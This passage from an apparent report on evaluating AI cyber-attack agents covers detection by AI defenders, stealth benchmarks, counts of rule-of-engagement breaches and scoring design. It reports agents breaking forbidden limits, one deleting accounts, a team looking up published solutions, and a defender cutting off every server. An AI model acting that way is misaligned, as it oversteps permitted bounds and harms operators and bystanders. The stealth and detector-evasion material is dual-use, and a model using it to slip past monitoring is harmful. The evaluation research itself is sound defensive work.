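AISI's range designers recognised this gap early. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring as one limit of capture-the-flag tests and described ranges with defensive tools as the alternative.

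Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. On an imitation company network, they compared Claude Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini as defenders. Alias2-mini is a much smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware.

| Defender | Time until the defender noticed | Length of the attack | Machines taken, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no defender | 4 hours 11 minutes | 11 |
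| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 2 hours | 12 hours 9 minutes | 6 |
| alias2-mini | about 20 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes | 11 |

The smaller model detected the attacker much sooner but gained nothing from doing so. It left the old passwords in place and, in the fourth hour, locked itself out of its own machine. Each row is a single run (the first is the better of two), so the exact figures could easily change. But they show why a test should record separately when the defender detects an attack and whether the defender then stops it.

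Tests with active defenders need something like the availability points at Locked Shields, so that a defender can't win by making the company's services unavailable. On another network, with 30 machines, a single Opus 4.6 defender that cost $1.31 in model use kept the attacker from capturing anything by making every server unreachable, which would probably have shut out the company's own users too.

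A more serious problem is that a detection score depends on the detector. In the 20 experiments by Balassone and colleagues, the time to detection ranged from 8 minutes to more than 2 hours, and three attackers were never detected. One attacker went undetected despite making more than 80,000 password guesses, which is not stealthy behavior.

Network layout can matter even more. In the same experiments, the attacker took over machines in all ten runs on a company network with few internal barriers. On a military network with strong barriers, it took over no machines in nine of ten runs, and in the tenth it took over two, but only after the defender had finished. Detection times from different networks are therefore not comparable.

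Testers can deal with much of this by fixing the detectors, publishing their general design and testing against several. *ZERO-APT* (2026) defines three strengths of AI defender:

- The weakest has noisy logs and no detection rules.
- The middle one has clean logs and four rules.
- The strongest also has information about the attacker's methods and a record of past detections.

If one agent is harder to detect than another at all three strengths, the finding is fairly robust. Testers should also save the network traffic and logs so they can run better detectors over the same attack later. This reanalysis works only for defenders who only watch, because a defender's actions change what the attacker does next.

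*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) uses a cheaper approach, in which three language models read the record of each attack and vote on whether the agent was careless. Across 771 runs by eight models on 14 small tasks, agents solved the task in 68% of runs and did so cleanly in 44%. Kimi K3 solved 92% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81%, but their rates of clean solutions were nearly equal, at 53% and 54%. The instructions never mentioned stealth, so the results show what agents do by default, not how well they could hide.

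The three judges were unanimous in 88% of cases, but Dawson and Wood haven't yet compared their votes with those of human experts, and all three judges were also among the models under test. No real detector monitored the attacks. Some failures also concern damage more than visibility. In one task, an agent proved a flaw existed by creating a disposable account, while another changed and then deleted all five existing accounts. The second agent was noisier, but deleting the accounts would matter even if nobody had noticed.

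### Rules of engagement and a count of breaches

The best current template for this part of a test is *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 web-security tasks. An agent can complete each task only by doing something the rules forbid, such as reassigning a customer's support ticket to itself, so any success under the rules proves a breach. Each agent attempts every task three times without the rules, to show whether it can complete the task, and six times with them.

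Caldwell and colleagues ran eight models 1,440 times under the rules. In 227 runs, a successful attack proved that the agent had broken the rules. A language model then read the records of the other runs and identified 331 more breaches. In 46 of these, the agent had obtained the forbidden information but never handed it in. In the rest, it had broken the rules without finding the information it was looking for. Checking only the results would have missed more than half of the 558 breaches.

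The total is probably somewhat too high. An expert checked 50 of the runs the judge had flagged and found a real breach in only 36. The expert also checked 50 runs the judge had cleared and found none. If the same error rate applied to all the runs, the true total would be about 465, or roughly a third of the runs.

Counting breaches is cheap once testers have written clear rules. In a trial on records that people had already labelled, the judge cost about 23 cents per record. The style of the rules seems to matter little. A formal document produced no consistent improvement over a casual message, so testers can't assume that military language will make an agent more obedient.

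Rule-breaking is easy to misread without a measure of ability. Trinity Large Thinking kept to the rules in 87% of runs, the best result, but it completed only 12% of the tasks when nothing was forbidden, so it may often not have got far enough to break a rule. Differences between capable models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81% of the tasks without rules and obeyed the rules in 70% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71% and obeyed the rules in 34%.

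These tasks also put agents under unusual pressure, because an agent that obeys the rules fails. A mission modelled on Crossed Swords could include a lawful way to succeed. For example, if the lawyers forbid entering the contractor's server, the agent could still go through the base's offices. Entering the server anyway would then be a clearer sign of poor judgement.

AISI's July incident shows why the rules have to be explicit. AISI found 19 actions outside the intended limits in 10 of 122 runs, but nobody had told the agents to leave people on the internet alone. In some runs, a faulty instruction had also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. The incident is therefore better evidence of what agents may do when nobody has stated a limit than of whether they would respect one.

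Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so counting only actions makes the problem look more widespread than it was. Counting only runs doesn't show how far that agent went. Testers should publish both counts and a severity rating, because a single connection to a wrong address is much less serious than an attempt to deceive a stranger.

### Do agents need a team?

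Crossed Swords divides its red team into specialists, partly because few people are expert in websites, radio networks and forensics at once. A single model may know enough about all three, so dividing the work among agents in the same way could create unnecessary handovers. The test would then measure how well agents cope with an awkward organisation.

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect teams to help much. On a practice network with 15 machines, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 alone, with helpers that couldn't communicate with each other, and as a team with a shared channel. The best run of each kind captured 14 of 27 hidden texts by legitimate means. The team captured 19 at first, but the researchers disqualified five because the team had looked up published solutions. More agents can even interfere with each other. The alias2-mini defender that locked itself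 out had 66 agents working in parallel, mostly on the wrong things.

Teams of agents can still be very capable. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested agents and human professionals on a university network with about 8,000 machines. The multi-agent system outperformed nine of the ten professionals, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork, since the same model might have done as well alone.

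To decide whether agents should use the Crossed Swords roles, testers can compare a single agent, a team that organises itself and a team with those roles, all with the same total token budget. Otherwise, a team of five could get five times as many tokens as a single agent, and so more attempts. A step count would show only that a team stopped making progress, but the records would show where it failed, for example when one agent found a password and the agent that needed it never received it.

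Some of the human roles limit what the attackers may do, and these may be worth keeping even if a single agent does all the technical work. The commander decides what to attack, and the lawyers can object before anyone enters a neutral server. A test could let a person or a separate agent refuse the attacking agent's requests to take such steps, then count how often the attacker asks, how often it accepts a refusal and how often it goes ahead anyway.

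### Real devices as the last step

Testers can use a physical target to check whether an agent's command had the intended effect and whether the effect lasted. A count of the steps an agent completes normally stops when the agent gains control, so it doesn't measure these effects. Testing on real controllers can also reveal that an attack works only in software.

Real devices are slow to restore and easy to damage. The money for one real controller might instead pay for simulations of three different plants, and testers would probably learn more about an agent's general ability from those than from a single manufacturer's device. Most tests should therefore rely mainly on simulation and use real devices to check it.

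Such a check needs few runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of a large number of simulated runs but in only three of ten on the real device. If the device were no harder than the simulation, a result that poor would occur less than 0.1% of the time. Ten runs would be enough to show that something was wrong with the simulation, but would give only a rough estimate of the real success rate.

### A scoring example

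Testers may want to combine progress and detection into one number. A simple invented formula is:

```
Score = M − λD
```

*M* is the weighted share of milestones that the agent reached, *D* is the share reached after the defenders first detected the agent, and λ sets how heavily detection counts. Suppose two agents attempt a mission with ten equally weighted milestones. Agent A reaches nine, six of them after detection, while Agent B reaches six, one of them after detection.

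| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones reached (*M*) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reached after detection (*D*) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score at λ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Score at λ = 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Agent A leads at 0.5 and agent B at 0.7. They tie at 0.6, where both score 0.54.

The formula gives a milestone reached after detection only 1 − λ of its normal value. Detection makes no difference at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 only progress made before detection counts, and B leads by 0.5 to 0.3. A high λ makes sense against an adversary who disconnects machines within minutes, and a low one against an adversary who reads the logs the next morning. Whoever sets λ can therefore determine which agent scores higher by choosing which kind of adversary to assume.

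The total also doesn't show whether the mission succeeded, because the milestone Agent A missed might be a minor piece of intelligence or the fuel pumps. Help Net Security reported that AISI's researchers have cautioned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability. A total that includes an arbitrary weight calls for even more caution. Testers should publish *M*, *D* and the final effect beside any total, so that readers can apply their own weight.

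The scoring formula should not include breaches. If a breach only lost an agent points, the agent could break into a neutral hospital and make up the loss by reaching two more milestones.

### Would measuring stealth teach it?

Developers can train models to do better on a test that rewards agents for avoiding detection. Criminals could also use a public ranking to see which model is hardest to catch. These concerns are plausible because Dawson and Wood offer their benchmark partly to help people develop stealthier agents, and they have released the tasks, records and judging software.

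They also point out that every failure of stealth is a chance to detect the attack, and that a judge able to recognise such failures could serve as an alarm. Defenders need to know which attacks their tools miss. So does a government deciding how dangerous a model is, because an agent that takes over a network only after setting off every alarm is less of a threat to a well-defended company. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes the use of language models in cybersecurity as inherently dual use, and stealth is a particularly clear example.

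I think the benefit to defenders justifies measuring stealth, but not publishing everything. Evaluators could publish how often and how quickly each type of detector caught the agents, and share the attack records and exact detection rules only with defenders. They could also present the result as a score for the detector, such as "The standard tools detected nine of ten attacks within an hour." That is useful to defenders and does little to promote an attacking agent.

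Testers also shouldn't use the score as a training reward, and should keep some detectors secret so that developers can't tune a model to all of them. A developer could still build a private version of the test, but any developer who wants to can already do that, and without independent measurements nobody else would know how well it had worked.

Avoiding damage is different from evading detection, and testers can encourage it openly. Everyone except a saboteur benefits if an agent leaves existing accounts alone. Combining the two in a single stealth score makes it harder to reward agents for avoiding damage without also rewarding evasion.

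### A minimal test

A useful first version needs neither role-players nor industrial hardware. It needs five things:

1. **A fixed range image.** Testers save a complete copy of the network, its detectors and the rules, and restore it before every run. They keep the copy unpublished, so that later models can't learn the answers in training.
2. **Repeated runs.** Thirty runs per agent would put a success rate near 50% within about 18 percentage points. AISI's figure of roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 implies a cost of about $2,550, though other models can cost more. A single run may be quite unrepresentative. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 98 different strategies in 100 runs by GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Runs must also be independent. In AISI's July incident, one agent left accounts and instructions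 online that later agents found and used.
3. **A human baseline.** Professionals attack the same image once each, with the same starting access, rules and time limit. If the detectors notice them as quickly as they notice the agents, early detection says more about the range than about AI.
4. **Logged help.** Testers record every message that a person sends to the agent during a run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues disclose that their operator sometimes had to write "continue" when the agent paused, but gave no tactical advice. Even that is worth counting, because an agent that stops overnight to wait for a reply can't work unattended.
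5. **Separate measures.** Testers publish each of the results below for every agent and for the human baseline, with any combined score beside them.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Effect | Whether it occurred, when, and how long it lasted |
| Progress | Weighted share of milestones reached |
| Detection | Time of first detection and share of milestones reached afterwards, for each detector |
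| Breaches | Runs with a breach, number of breaches and their severity |
| Help | Number, time and wording of human messages |
| Cost | Hours, tokens and money |

Testers can measure attribution from the same saved traffic and logs. They can later add a second starting point, where agents must gain the first foothold before continuing, and check a simulated plant against real devices, without changing the results already collected.
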